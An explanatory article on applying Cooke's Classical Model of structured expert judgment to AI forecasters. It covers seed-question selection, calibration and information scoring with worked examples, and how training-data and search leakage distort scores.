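# Weighting AI forecasters on questions that will not resolve for decades

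## Why a forecast for 2060 cannot be scored now, and what seed questions offer

Structured expert judgment is a family of procedures for combining several experts' opinions into one probability distribution when nobody can measure the quantity that a decision depends on. Roger Cooke proposed the best-known version, the Classical Model, which tests each expert on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. Engineers were using it by the late 1980s, and volcanologists and public-health researchers adopted it later. The same arithmetic works for AI systems, which now produce forecasts for dates decades away in a few minutes each.

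In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried two of these systems on a question about respiratory infections such as the common cold, which some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end. He asked how likely it was that the US infection rate would halve by 2040. According to his post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten, a system from the company FutureSearch worked for five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and returned 7%. A system from another company, Preseen, returned 8.8%. A human superforecaster (one of the small group of people with the best records in forecasting competitions) gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one reads the question's ambiguous wording.

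The closeness of these numbers is some reason to rely on them, but a weaker one than it seems. AI forecasters of this kind are usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude, plus a program that takes it through a long research process, so two of them may well have been trained on the same text and searched the same websites. If that material is misleading, they will agree and both be wrong. Alexander also requested the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement was funding, and got 1% from FutureSearch and 2.2% from Preseen. These forecasts were closer in percentage points than the ones on colds, but Alexander set them aside because he thought such a treaty was probably outside the range of things these systems are good at. He may be right, but then we need evidence other than agreement to judge which questions fall within that range.

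Cooke and Goossens (2008) argue more generally, in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, that a method for using expert judgments should not aim for agreement. Experts come to agree through science itself, by measuring things. A decision-maker consults them before that has happened, when they are uncertain and can be expected to differ.

Waiting until 2040 might provide little evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose a rival had said 30% where the first forecaster said 7%, and the rate does not halve. The first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.93 and the rival gave it 0.70, so after fourteen years the evidence favors the first by a factor of only 0.93/0.70, or about 1.3. The outcome may also be too unclear to score. FutureSearch's output included a warning that the United States does not routinely count colds across the population, and that behavior during the pandemic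 distorted the baseline.

### Calibrated, informative and honest

A forecast of an event states its probability. For a quantity, forecasters usually state quantiles, which are values they think the truth will fall below with a given probability, most often 5%, 50% or 95%. Someone forecasting the number of colds per American adult in 2040 might give 1.2, 2.3 and 3.0. That means a 5% chance that the truth is below 1.2, an even chance that it is below 2.3, and a 90% chance that it is between 1.2 and 3.0. If today's rate were 2.4, this forecast would imply a 5% chance that the rate will fall by more than half.

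A forecaster is calibrated if, over many questions, things happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give the example of an expert who states 90% ranges for ten quantities. About one true value should fall outside its range. If three do, the expert may still be well calibrated but unlucky, since someone whose probabilities are exactly right would do that badly or worse 7% of the time. The chance is 1% for four or more misses and 0.2% for five or more. The calibration score in the Classical Model is a p-value of this kind, from a somewhat fuller test that also checks the medians. Small probabilities on yes-or-no questions are much harder to check. If a forecaster says 7% on each of twenty unrelated questions and none of the events happens, we learn very little, because that occurs 23% of the time when 7% is right.

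A forecaster can achieve good calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Colson and Cooke compare two 90% ranges for the share of a population exposed to some hazard, one from 3% to 90% and the other from 5% to 10%. Both may contain the truth, but only the narrower one is much help to a health ministry. Analysts call this narrowness informativeness and measure it against a flat background distribution. But a forecaster can look as informative as it likes by placing its quantiles close together, whatever the truth turns out to be. Analysts therefore have to consider calibration and informativeness together.

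For single events, a scoring rule combines the forecast and the outcome into one number. Two are standard, and in the form used here a lower number is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. For FutureSearch's 7%:

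- Brier: (0.07 − 0)² = 0.0049 if the rate of infections does not halve, and (0.07 − 1)² = 0.8649 if it does.
- Log: −ln 0.93 = 0.073 if it does not halve, and −ln 0.07 = 2.66 if it does.

The Brier and log scores differ most on extreme forecasts. If a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the log score.

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating what it believes. Some simple rules lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 7% and says 7% expects a penalty of 0.07 × 0.93 + 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.130. By saying 0% it would expect only 0.07, so the rule rewards it for claiming a certainty it does not have. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.0651 to 0.07. Strict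 propriety matters a good deal once scores determine influence, because experts, or the companies that tune AI systems, will then have a reason to maximize the score.

Human superforecasters earned their reputation through scoring rules of this sort. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project used the Brier score to rate large numbers of volunteers on their forecasts of current events, then selected a small group with the best results. Interviewed by Nane and Hanea (2021) in *Building on Foundations*, Cooke calls the project a success but thinks it needs too much time and too many experts for use in science and engineering. The more basic obstacle for a question about 2060 is that the outcome arrives after the decision, so forecasters have to be scored on other questions.

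### Seed questions and target questions

In the Classical Model, each forecaster answers two sets of questions. The decision depends on the target questions, whose answers nobody knows. The seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers, or soon will, but the forecaster does not. Both sets use the same quantiles, so the analyst can score a forecaster on the seed questions and use that score to weight the forecaster's answers to the target questions.

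Colson and Cooke describe a study by Rothlisberger and colleagues of the damage that invasive species arriving by ship have done to the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered thirteen seed questions about 2006 figures that federal agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish landed commercially and the number of days people spent sport fishing. The 41 target questions covered the same items in 2025, and also what the figures for both years would have been if the invasive species had never arrived. No one can ever observe those hypothetical figures, so the seed questions were the only possible test of the experts' estimates of them. All nine experts had strong credentials, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

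The method depends on the assumption that a forecaster that does well on the seed questions deserves more weight on the target question. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) lists this among the model's main assumptions. It holds only if differences in seed scores come from lasting differences between forecasters, since luck on a dozen questions will not repeat itself, and if those lasting differences also affect performance on the target. Cooke and Goossens concede that no theorem guarantees that weighting by performance beats giving every forecaster equal weight. It is easy to construct artificial examples in which performance weighting does worse.

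Cooke and Goossens defend the method partly by challenging the person who commissioned the study to say whether two experts should have equal influence on the questions that cannot be checked. One expert has given overconfident answers that missed the truth on every question that could be checked, and the other has given narrow ranges that contained it about as often as they should. If the commissioner still wants them to have equal influence, Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights, as long as the resulting combination is acceptably calibrated. Otherwise, the commissioner needs a way to tell the experts apart, and the obvious alternative, reputation, has a poor record. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which the experts' rankings of one another tracked years of experience and publications, but not performance.

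Another argument for seed questions is procedural. Cooke wanted the parties to a dispute to commit to the method before seeing its result. He calls this rational consensus. The parties don't have to personally believe the combined forecast, but one that rejects it afterwards has to show which condition of scientific method the procedure broke. This is attractive for policy questions, where people tend to start doubting a forecaster after hearing the forecast. But it depends on everyone accepting the seed questions as relevant. Cooke and Goossens say that where no such questions exist, the analyst should give up on rational consensus and settle for a more modest goal, such as surveying expert opinion.

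### Where the Classical Model came from

The Classical Model came out of industrial safety. Simon French, a statistician who saw the early work firsthand, tells its history in a chapter of Hanea, Nane and colleagues (2021), *Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis*. In 1976, an accident at a chemical plant contaminated the area around the Italian town of Seveso with dioxin, and European law then required governments to regulate such plants. The Dutch government wanted risk assessments but had too little data on many risks. In the second half of the 1980s, it paid for a project on expert opinion in which Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed the model. They tried it on a spacecraft propulsion system, on leaking pipe flanges at a chemical company and on contamination in a fermentation plant. In the fermentation trial, the organizers rushed the explanation,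 and only one expert returned a usable form. Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) then set out the full theory. "Classical" refers to classical hypothesis testing, because the analyst treats each expert's quantiles as a hypothesis and tests it against the seed answers.

The typical problem, as Cooke described it to Nane and Hanea, involves about ten experts and up to a hundred uncertain quantities. Cooke and Goossens add that the field must have real measurements close to the quantity in question, even though nobody can measure the quantity itself. Their model case is the toxicity of a chemical in humans, which researchers could measure in principle but do not, for obvious reasons, though they can draw on results from other species. Some questions about 2060 resemble this case, but others do not. Colson and Cooke pass on a warning that there may be no predictive expertise to find where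 an outcome depends heavily on human behavior. That warning seems to apply to a treaty between two governments and, in part, to the halving of colds, which depends on whether people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

### Three gaps

Results on seed questions can support an AI forecast for 2060 only if they generalize from those questions to others, from near dates to distant ones, and from human experts to AI systems.

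Seed questions can differ from target questions even when the two look closely related. In an early study of space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked particles added to orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, and the targets concerned debris over the following ten years. Cooke and Goossens count the seeds as a failure because the experts did not know the yearly numbers and assumed steady growth, while the real numbers varied almost at random. The form of a question matters too. Hanea and Nane mention two studies that compared how well experts state quantiles for single quantities with how well they judge the dependence between quantities. If anything, experts who did better at one tended to do worse at the other.

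Seed questions also have short horizons, because their answers have to arrive while the analyst can still use them. The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the answer. For most seeds it is a year or two at most, and for many it is zero, because the answer already exists in an unpublished report. Answering such questions well mainly takes knowledge of the present and of ordinary variation from year to year. Cooke and Goossens describe a panel on Dutch property rents whose targets could be checked against what happened, but the check came after one year. AI forecasters now compete with the best humans on questions that resolve within months, but Alexander is much less sure about slow changes across a whole society. For example, in explaining its 7%, FutureSearch calls a halving in fourteen years "without transformative AI acceleration" an extraordinarily high bar.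 FutureSearch does not say how much of the 7% comes from futures in which AI does speed up medicine, and seed questions about next winter's infections would not test that part of the forecast.

The evidence for the Classical Model also comes from people, and may not apply fully to AI forecasters. An AI forecaster may have the answer to a seed question in its training data or find it by searching. This is called leakage, and it makes a high score poor evidence of foresight. A score also applies to only one combination of model, version, prompt and tools. Companies replace their models every few months, and the old score may be a poor guide to the new model's skill. Several forecasters built on the same model may share the same errors. However, AI systems can answer many more seed questions than people can, which removes the worst practical limit on the method. Human experts tire after about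 two hours, according to Cooke and Goossens, and most of the 33 later studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed had only ten seed questions. At the $8 per question that Alexander paid, five hundred would cost $4,000, although fifty questions about the same flu season provide far less evidence than fifty unrelated ones.

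## Choosing the seed questions

An analyst choosing seed questions has to decide which field they should come from, whether their answers should already exist, and how many to ask. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) sets out the options. Domain questions fall within the experts' own field, and adjacent questions come from a neighboring field where the experts should still be able to make an educated guess. A prediction has an answer that does not exist when the expert responds, while a retrodiction has one that exists but that the expert has not seen.

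Cooke and Goossens rate domain predictions highest, because they come closest to the target, and adjacent retrodictions lowest, with the two mixed types tied in between. But the types they rate higher are less convenient to use. An analyst can find retrodictions in existing data and score them the same day, whereas a domain prediction may take months to resolve, if anyone is measuring the quantity at all.

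In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, the target is the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. A good domain question, asked in November 2019, is the share in 2015–2018, which the World Health Organization will report a month later. In another example, the target is *Salmonella* infections in the Dutch provinces, and analysts can draw domain retrodictions from confidential reports of past outbreaks there. If the target were infections across the whole European Union, the same reports would yield only adjacent questions. In a third, the target was the effect of a parasite on an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect, so there were no domain data. The analysts asked instead about the same parasite in a different oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

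The vaccination example is arguably retrodiction, since by November 2019 those children had already been vaccinated or not. But an unpublished figure is as unknown to an expert as a future one, so the question still tests calibration.

Cooke and Goossens advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Wrocław, because experts do no better on them than the public. Such questions would be even less suitable for a language model, which has probably been trained on the answers. The evidence for adjacent retrodictions is also weak. Cooke and Goossens say there is "no direct proof" that doing well on them goes with doing well on the target. Their only evidence is an experiment in which more experienced people did better on adjacent retrodictions but no better on general knowledge. This links performance on the seeds to experience, but not to accuracy on the target.

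### The same kind of judgment

A seed score measures the skill the seeds require, so it is informative about the target only if the target requires the same skill. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, therefore want seeds that resemble the target as closely as possible. Hanea and Nane add that the seeds should require the same kind of thinking as the target rather than test memory. If the target requires experts to combine several uncertain factors, such as how warm the ocean will get and how ice responds to warm water, the seeds should too. The analyst should also avoid mixing questions about quantities with yes-or-no questions in one study.

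Practitioners usually argue for a resemblance by naming something that stays the same between seed and target. In the vaccination and Great Lakes studies, the quantity stays the same and only the year changes. Goossens and Cooke describe a case where the physical process stays the same. Measuring how widely a toxic cloud has spread is impractical 50 km from its source but possible at 1 km, and similar physics governs both. With the oysters, each seed keeps either the parasite or the host and changes the other.

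These arguments depend on the assumption that the remaining difference doesn't matter. That seems a fair assumption for a cloud of gas, but a much riskier one for an ice sheet that may start to behave differently once it has warmed by another two degrees.

### How many to ask

Cooke and Goossens recommend at least ten seeds, and preferably more, for each sub-field in a study. A panel on sea level might need ten on melting at the surface of the ice and another ten on glaciers flowing into the sea. Several seeds may come from one experiment if there are enough other experiments to keep the seeds reasonably independent. Goossens and Cooke call ten "certainly sufficient." Hanea and Nane disagree and recommend at least fifteen for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions. They say such numbers come from practical experience, since nobody has properly studied how quickly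 experts tire.

A small calculation suggests that using more seed questions makes overconfidence easier to detect. Suppose an overconfident forecaster's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, and the analyst fails anyone who misses three or more of ten seeds. The overconfident forecaster would fail 62% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated one 7% of the time. With fifteen seeds and a failing mark of four misses, the figures are 70% and 6%. With fifty unrelated seeds and a failing mark of nine, they are 98% and 6%. Few people would answer fifty seed questions. For AI forecasters, the limit is the supply of questions whose answers they could not already have.

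### Leakage from training

Goossens and Cooke warn about experts who have access to the experiment that a seed comes from, because they can give a narrow range around the right value. This is an occasional problem with human experts, and the analyst can ask who has worked with the data, but it is the normal situation with language models. Developers train them on a large part of the public internet up to a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data end, so any value published before then may have been in the training data.

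Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tested for such traces. They asked seven openly available models whether US economic growth was above or below 2% in a given quarter between 2000 and 2024, providing only the date. The score was the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing should give about 0.5. But one small model reached 0.64 although it could not have seen most of the outcomes, apparently because its guesses favored the right eras. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared the seven with models trained only on text from before each outcome, and six of the seven scored clearly higher. The data were too limited to show whether the models could recall individual quarters or only which years were good.

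It is harder to tell how much this matters for a forecast. Arunkumar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from memory when the same models read central-bank documents to help estimate current growth. But the estimated benefits were a few percent, and their test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9 to 13% or more in the typical error.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date only partly works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of that advantage. Reading the models' written reasoning did not help to catch the problem, because models trained to reason at length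 almost never mentioned later events, yet kept a larger advantage than the others.

To check whether the later questions were just harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both.

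Even this gap may be partly legitimate, because a model with a later cutoff has also been trained on more recent background news, which a forecaster is entitled to use. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models on questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so no answer could have leaked. Four still did better on the older questions, a pattern that auditors usually take as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish leakage from more recent background knowledge. The analyst needs an outside reference, such as a second model known to be free of leakage. Using such references, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage around the cutoff dates they tested in five models that the usual check would have flagged.

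*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading programs built on language models, cites a test in which such programs' Sharpe ratios (a measure of return relative to risk) fell by 51 to 62% after the models' training cutoff. Leakage is a likely cause, but stale knowledge would also lower the ratios.

So analysts should not assume that the answer to every old question has leaked. But when one has, even a vague memory of it is enough to distort the score. A forecaster with no knowledge of the outcome that gives 40% to an event that then happens has a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, and that drop is three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer outright.

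### Leakage from search

Most serious AI forecasters also search the web. To test one on a past event, researchers commonly set the search engine to return only pages from before the supposed forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited this practice on about 390 Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. With Google's date filter, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major information from after the date, and searches for 41% returned a page that revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

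Later information gets past the filter in several ways. The search engine dated a database of missile launches to 2017, when the database first appeared, but its owners kept adding launches through 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar linking to news from December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A leak is harder to notice when a page reveals the answer by omission. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and included no war.

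El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on one model's forecasts for 93 yes-or-no questions. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. With the pages that leaked most, its score was 0.11, which made it look like an excellent forecaster. They had picked questions for which at least one page gave the answer away, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

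Removing the bad pages does not remove all the hindsight. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The city's virology institute featured prominently, probably because today's search engine ranks old pages by what has mattered since. The choice of question can also leak the answer. Suppose someone tests a forecaster in 2025 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if the answer was no.

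### Defenses and what they cost

The safest defense is to ask questions that resolve after the model is fixed. Paleka and colleagues recommend counting from the model's release date, because its training data may extend past the stated cutoff. When they told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was later, it gave the exact date of a presidential meeting in November, though it could have guessed. Information from after the release date can still reach the model if the company updates the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.

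This defense takes time and work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at FutureSearch that drafted 14,073 questions in under a week in the fall of 2025 and kept 1,499 of them. All were due to resolve by the end of December, and another set of AI agents looked up the answers in January. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions had to be thrown out and that the agents got about 5% of the answers wrong. A careful person needed 13 minutes per question, or about 325 hours for the full set. Those questions cannot serve as clean seeds for a model trained on text from 2026.

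Questions about unpublished measurements can be scored without waiting for them to resolve. Colson and Cooke suggest drawing them from forthcoming reports, unpublished data, and new combinations or subgroups of existing data. New combinations and subgroups are risky with an AI forecaster, which may be able to download the data and compute the answer. The other sources require someone with access to keep the numbers private, and outsiders cannot check the scores until the numbers are published. Cooke and Goossens add that the analyst should, if possible, not know the seed values during the elicitation. That seems just as wise when the analyst is writing a prompt, since its wording can give away an answer.

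A third defense is to freeze the evidence. For *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) took 1,417 of the FutureSearch questions and stored about 10,100 web pages for each, collected when the questions were new. Any model with an earlier training cutoff can research the questions offline, as often as needed, without seeing later pages. But freezing the pages doesn't remove later knowledge that a model gained in training. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use such knowledge when it answered these questions, so within months the set was already becoming unsuitable for newer models. El Lahib and colleagues also note that FutureSearch's search tool used live Google results to rank the stored pages, which may let in some hindsight.

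In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) kept live web search but filtered the results. They used only questions from after each model's stated cutoff, restricted the search by date, and had a second model remove any result that mentioned later events. An audit found leakage in 1.37% of the remaining results. The method is easy to repeat, but it relies on the stated cutoffs being accurate. The search also covered material up to the day before each question resolved, so a good score is little evidence that a model can forecast far ahead.

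### Clean seeds have short horizons

Even with these defenses, a resolved question whose outcome the model had no access to cannot have a horizon longer than the time since the model's training data ended. For Claude Opus 4.7, that was eleven months in December 2026. A clean ten-year test of the same model would be complete in 2036, when hardly anyone would still be using it. An analyst can get longer horizons now by asking about older events, but the answers may be in the training data. Models trained only on old text would allow longer clean tests, but so far they are small and weak.

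Human panels face a milder version of this problem, because a person who made forecasts in 1996 can still join a panel in 2026. AI forecasters have no such record, and the large sets of clean questions now available are a poor match for a target in 2100. In the FutureSearch questions, forecasters give the probability of an event within about eleven weeks, usually in policy, diplomacy, markets or the courts. A forecaster can do well on them by reading the news carefully and judging how fast institutions move, but a forecast for 2100 depends on slow processes that barely change in eleven weeks.

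Seed questions based on unpublished measurements can cover a long period even though the analyst already has the answers. They test whether the forecaster understands how a slow process responds to conditions over decades, but not foresight, because the forecaster still knows roughly what happened in the world during that period.

### Six seeds for the ice sheets

Suppose an analyst in December 2026 wants forecasts of how many centimeters the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to global sea level by 2100. Ice sheets lose ice through surface melting and through glaciers that flow into the sea. The six draft seeds below ask for the same quantiles as the target. "Shared causes" means anything that would push the answers to several seeds in the same direction.

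| Seed | Relevance | Leakage | Shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Greenland's net ice loss in the year to September 2027 | High, but one year depends heavily on weather | None if forecasts are recorded now | Greenland's 2027 summer, with seed 2 |
| 2. Largest area of Greenland melting on any day in summer 2027 | Medium; surface melting only | None, as for seed 1 | Greenland's 2027 summer, with seed 1 |
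| 3. Change in the speed of Thwaites Glacier, in West Antarctica, from January 2027 to January 2028 | High; concerns flow into the sea | None, as for seed 1 | Few |
| 4. Share of their volume that Swiss glaciers lose in the year to September 2027 | Low; an adjacent question | None, as for seed 1 | Perhaps some summer heat, with seeds 1 and 2 |
| 5. Retreat of one Greenland glacier from 1950 to 2020, from old aerial photographs that a team has measured but not published | High; covers seventy years | Some, through published work on nearby glaciers | Few |
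| 6. Antarctica's net ice loss in 2019, from published satellite data | High | Severe | Few |

The analyst must drop seed 6. It might suit a glaciologist answering without notes, but an AI forecaster could look up the answer or have absorbed it in training. Seeds 1 and 2 are clean, but a hot summer in Greenland would raise both answers, so together they provide little more evidence than one. The analyst should probably keep seed 1, which is closer to the target. Seed 4 is a fair test of calibration, but Swiss glaciers end on land, so it doesn't test how well a forecaster understands ice that flows into the sea.

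Seed 3 shows the conflict most clearly. It looks like the best of the predictions because it is clean and on the right subject, but it cannot separate the two views that matter most for 2100. One forecaster may expect Thwaites to collapse in the 2070s, and another may expect it to retreat slowly for centuries. Both could reasonably predict that the glacier's speed will hardly change in 2027, and they would then get nearly the same score.

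Seed 5 comes closer to doing so, because decades of retreat reflect how a glacier responds to warming and not just one year's weather. The analyst should pick the glacier at random from those in the photographs, since a famous one is more likely to appear in the training data and to have retreated dramatically. The forecaster will know how much Greenland warmed over those seventy years but can't know how much it will warm by 2100. The analyst can reduce that difference by rewording the target to assume a particular amount of warming, so that in both questions the forecaster is given the climate and predicts how the ice responds. Without seeds 2 and 6, only four remain, well short of the recommended ten per sub-field. The most useful additions would be more questions like seed 5, from other glaciers and other archives.

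## Scoring each forecaster on the seed questions

Suppose the analyst in the ice-sheet example finds enough unpublished photographs for twenty seed questions like the fifth one, each about what percentage of its 1950 area a particular glacier had lost by 2020. Three hypothetical AI forecasters, A, B and C, answer all twenty with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each forecaster gives the same three numbers for every glacier. A gives 20, 50 and 80, B gives 40, 50 and 60, and C gives 10, 50 and 90, so their medians match and only the widths of their ranges differ.

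The Classical Model gives each of them a calibration score and an information score.

### The calibration score

A forecaster's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers to a seed question into four bins. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the true answer has a 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05 chance of falling in these bins, from lowest to highest. Over twenty seed questions, the bins would contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers on average.

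The analyst counts how many true answers fell in each bin. For A, the counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. For B, they are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so eight answers fell outside B's ranges when only two should have. For C, they are 0, 10, 10 and 0.

The next step measures how far these counts are from the expected ones. Let *s* be the share of true answers that fell in a bin, *p* the expected share and *N* the number of seeds. Then

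T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s ln(s/p),

where an empty bin adds nothing. Statisticians call the sum the relative information of *s* with respect to *p*. It is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. For B:

- Each outer bin adds 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) = 0.277.
- Each inner bin adds 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.45) = −0.122.
- The four bins add up to 0.311, so T = 2 × 20 × 0.311 = 12.4.

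The last step converts T into a p-value, which is the calibration score. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix based on Cooke's book and courses, explains that if the true answers fall into the bins independently and with the stated probabilities, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to 1). The score is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as T. B's T is 12.4, so the spreadsheet formula CHISQ.DIST.RT(12.4, 3) gives B a score of about 0.006.

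| Forecaster | Quantiles | True answers per bin | T | Calibration score | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 | 1.15 |
| C | 10, 50, 90 | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A's perfect score took some luck, because a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right gets counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 less than 3% of the time. C's score shows that the test is slow to detect excessive caution. A calibrated forecaster would have no misses in twenty seeds 12% of the time, so C's result is not very unusual. C's score would fall below 0.05 only after 38 seeds without a miss, split evenly around the median.

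Human experts look more like B. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, only 140 of 530 experts in studies since 2006 would pass the test at the usual 5% level. The best and worst experts' scores in a study generally differed by a factor of ten thousand or more.

### The information score

The analyst needs a whole distribution to measure how concentrated a forecast is, but the forecaster has supplied only three quantiles. The Classical Model fills in the rest by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. The outer bins need end points, so the analyst sets an intrinsic range, outside which the distribution has no probability. The analyst usually takes the smallest interval that contains every forecaster's quantiles and the true answer, if known, and extends it by 10% of its length at each end. For a percentage, the analyst can use 0 to 100.

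The information score compares the forecast with a flat background, meaning a distribution that is uniform over the intrinsic range. Let *r* be the share of the intrinsic range that a bin covers. The score for one question is the sum over the four bins of p ln(p/r), and the analyst averages it over all the seeds. A's outer bins each cover 20% of the range and its inner bins 30%, which gives

2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.30) = −0.139 + 0.365 = 0.23.

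The same sum gives 1.15 for B and 0.04 for C. A flat forecast, with quantiles of 5, 50 and 95, would score 0, so C has provided almost no information.

The information score depends on how an expert spreads probability within the 90% range, as well as on the range's width. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert with quantiles of 15, 17 and 75. This expert's range is three times as wide as B's, but both score 1.15 because the expert put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

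A forecaster's information score also depends on the other forecasters, because their quantiles help set the intrinsic range. Suppose the quantity had no natural limits, and a fourth forecaster's absurd quantiles widened the range to between −100 and 200. A's score would rise from 0.23 to 1.15 and B's from 1.15 to 2.12, although neither had changed its forecast. B's score would fall from five times A's to less than twice A's. Information scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, and an analyst with an AI panel should check for absurd quantiles before scoring any forecaster. If the answers to a question range over more than four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane advise using a background that is flat on a logarithmic scale.

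### What memorized answers do to the scores

Leakage can make B look well calibrated. Suppose the model behind B memorized 8 of the 20 answers in training, and B gives narrow ranges around them. Those eight answers fall inside the ranges, about four on each side of the median. On the other twelve seeds, B is as overconfident as before, so the expected count is 12 × 0.20 = 2.4 in each outer bin and 12 × 0.30 + 4 = 7.6 in each inner bin. The resulting shares of 12, 38, 38 and 12% give T = 3.3 and a calibration score of about 0.35.

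B's score has risen from 0.006 to a respectable level, above C's, although B is no better at judging a glacier whose answer it has not seen. Because real counts are whole numbers, the actual score would be 0.62 with two answers in each outer bin, for example, or 0.10 with three. With fifteen memorized answers, the expected counts would be 1, 9, 9 and 1, so B would match A's perfect score while remaining badly overconfident about everything it had not memorized. Memorization would also raise B's information score. If B's ranges for the eight memorized answers were four points wide, its average information score would rise from 1.15 to about 1.7.

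This calculation assumes that B's memory is slightly inexact. An answer that equals the median is counted in the second bin, so if eight of B's medians were exact, all eight answers would fall there and B's score would be only about 0.05. Hanea and Nane describe the same effect with two experts whose answers to ten seeds were identical, except that four of one expert's medians were exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83. With an AI forecaster, the analyst should check for exact medians in any case, because they are a likely sign of leakage.

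### A p-value as a grade

Statisticians normally use a p-value to decide whether to reject a hypothesis, but the Classical Model uses it to grade forecasters. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* defends this use by arguing that the analyst is only measuring how well the data support the forecaster's probabilities, not rejecting anyone. That is fair for very low scores but doesn't justify reading much into the difference between two high ones. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's p-value is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such forecasters answered separate sets of seeds, one would score at least four times as high as the other about a quarter of the time, and A's score of 1 is about four times C's 0.24.

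Hanea and Nane therefore suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. Another reason not to take small differences seriously is that the chi-square approximation is poor for the usual number of seeds. With ten seeds, the counts cannot match the expected shares exactly, so the highest possible score is 0.83.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, accept that the test can detect only large differences, but point out that human panels usually contain them. This may be less true of AI panels, especially if several forecasters use the same underlying model.

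### The size of a miss

When B's range for a glacier is 40 to 60, the calibration score treats a true answer of 61 the same as one of 95, because both fall outside the range. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the features of the model that other researchers have questioned.

The interval score is an alternative that accounts for the size of a miss, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside it. If the answer is 61, B scores 20 + 20 × 1 = 40, which is better than A's 60 even though only A's range contained the answer. If the answer is 95, B scores 720 and A scores 360.

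The interval score is in the units of the question, so seeds measured in meters would count a hundred times as much if the analyst switched to centimeters. Dividing each error by the true value removes the units, but the result can become very large when the true value is close to zero. In the data that Nane and Cooke analyzed, which cover 526 experts in 49 studies, one expert's average relative error was more than a million.

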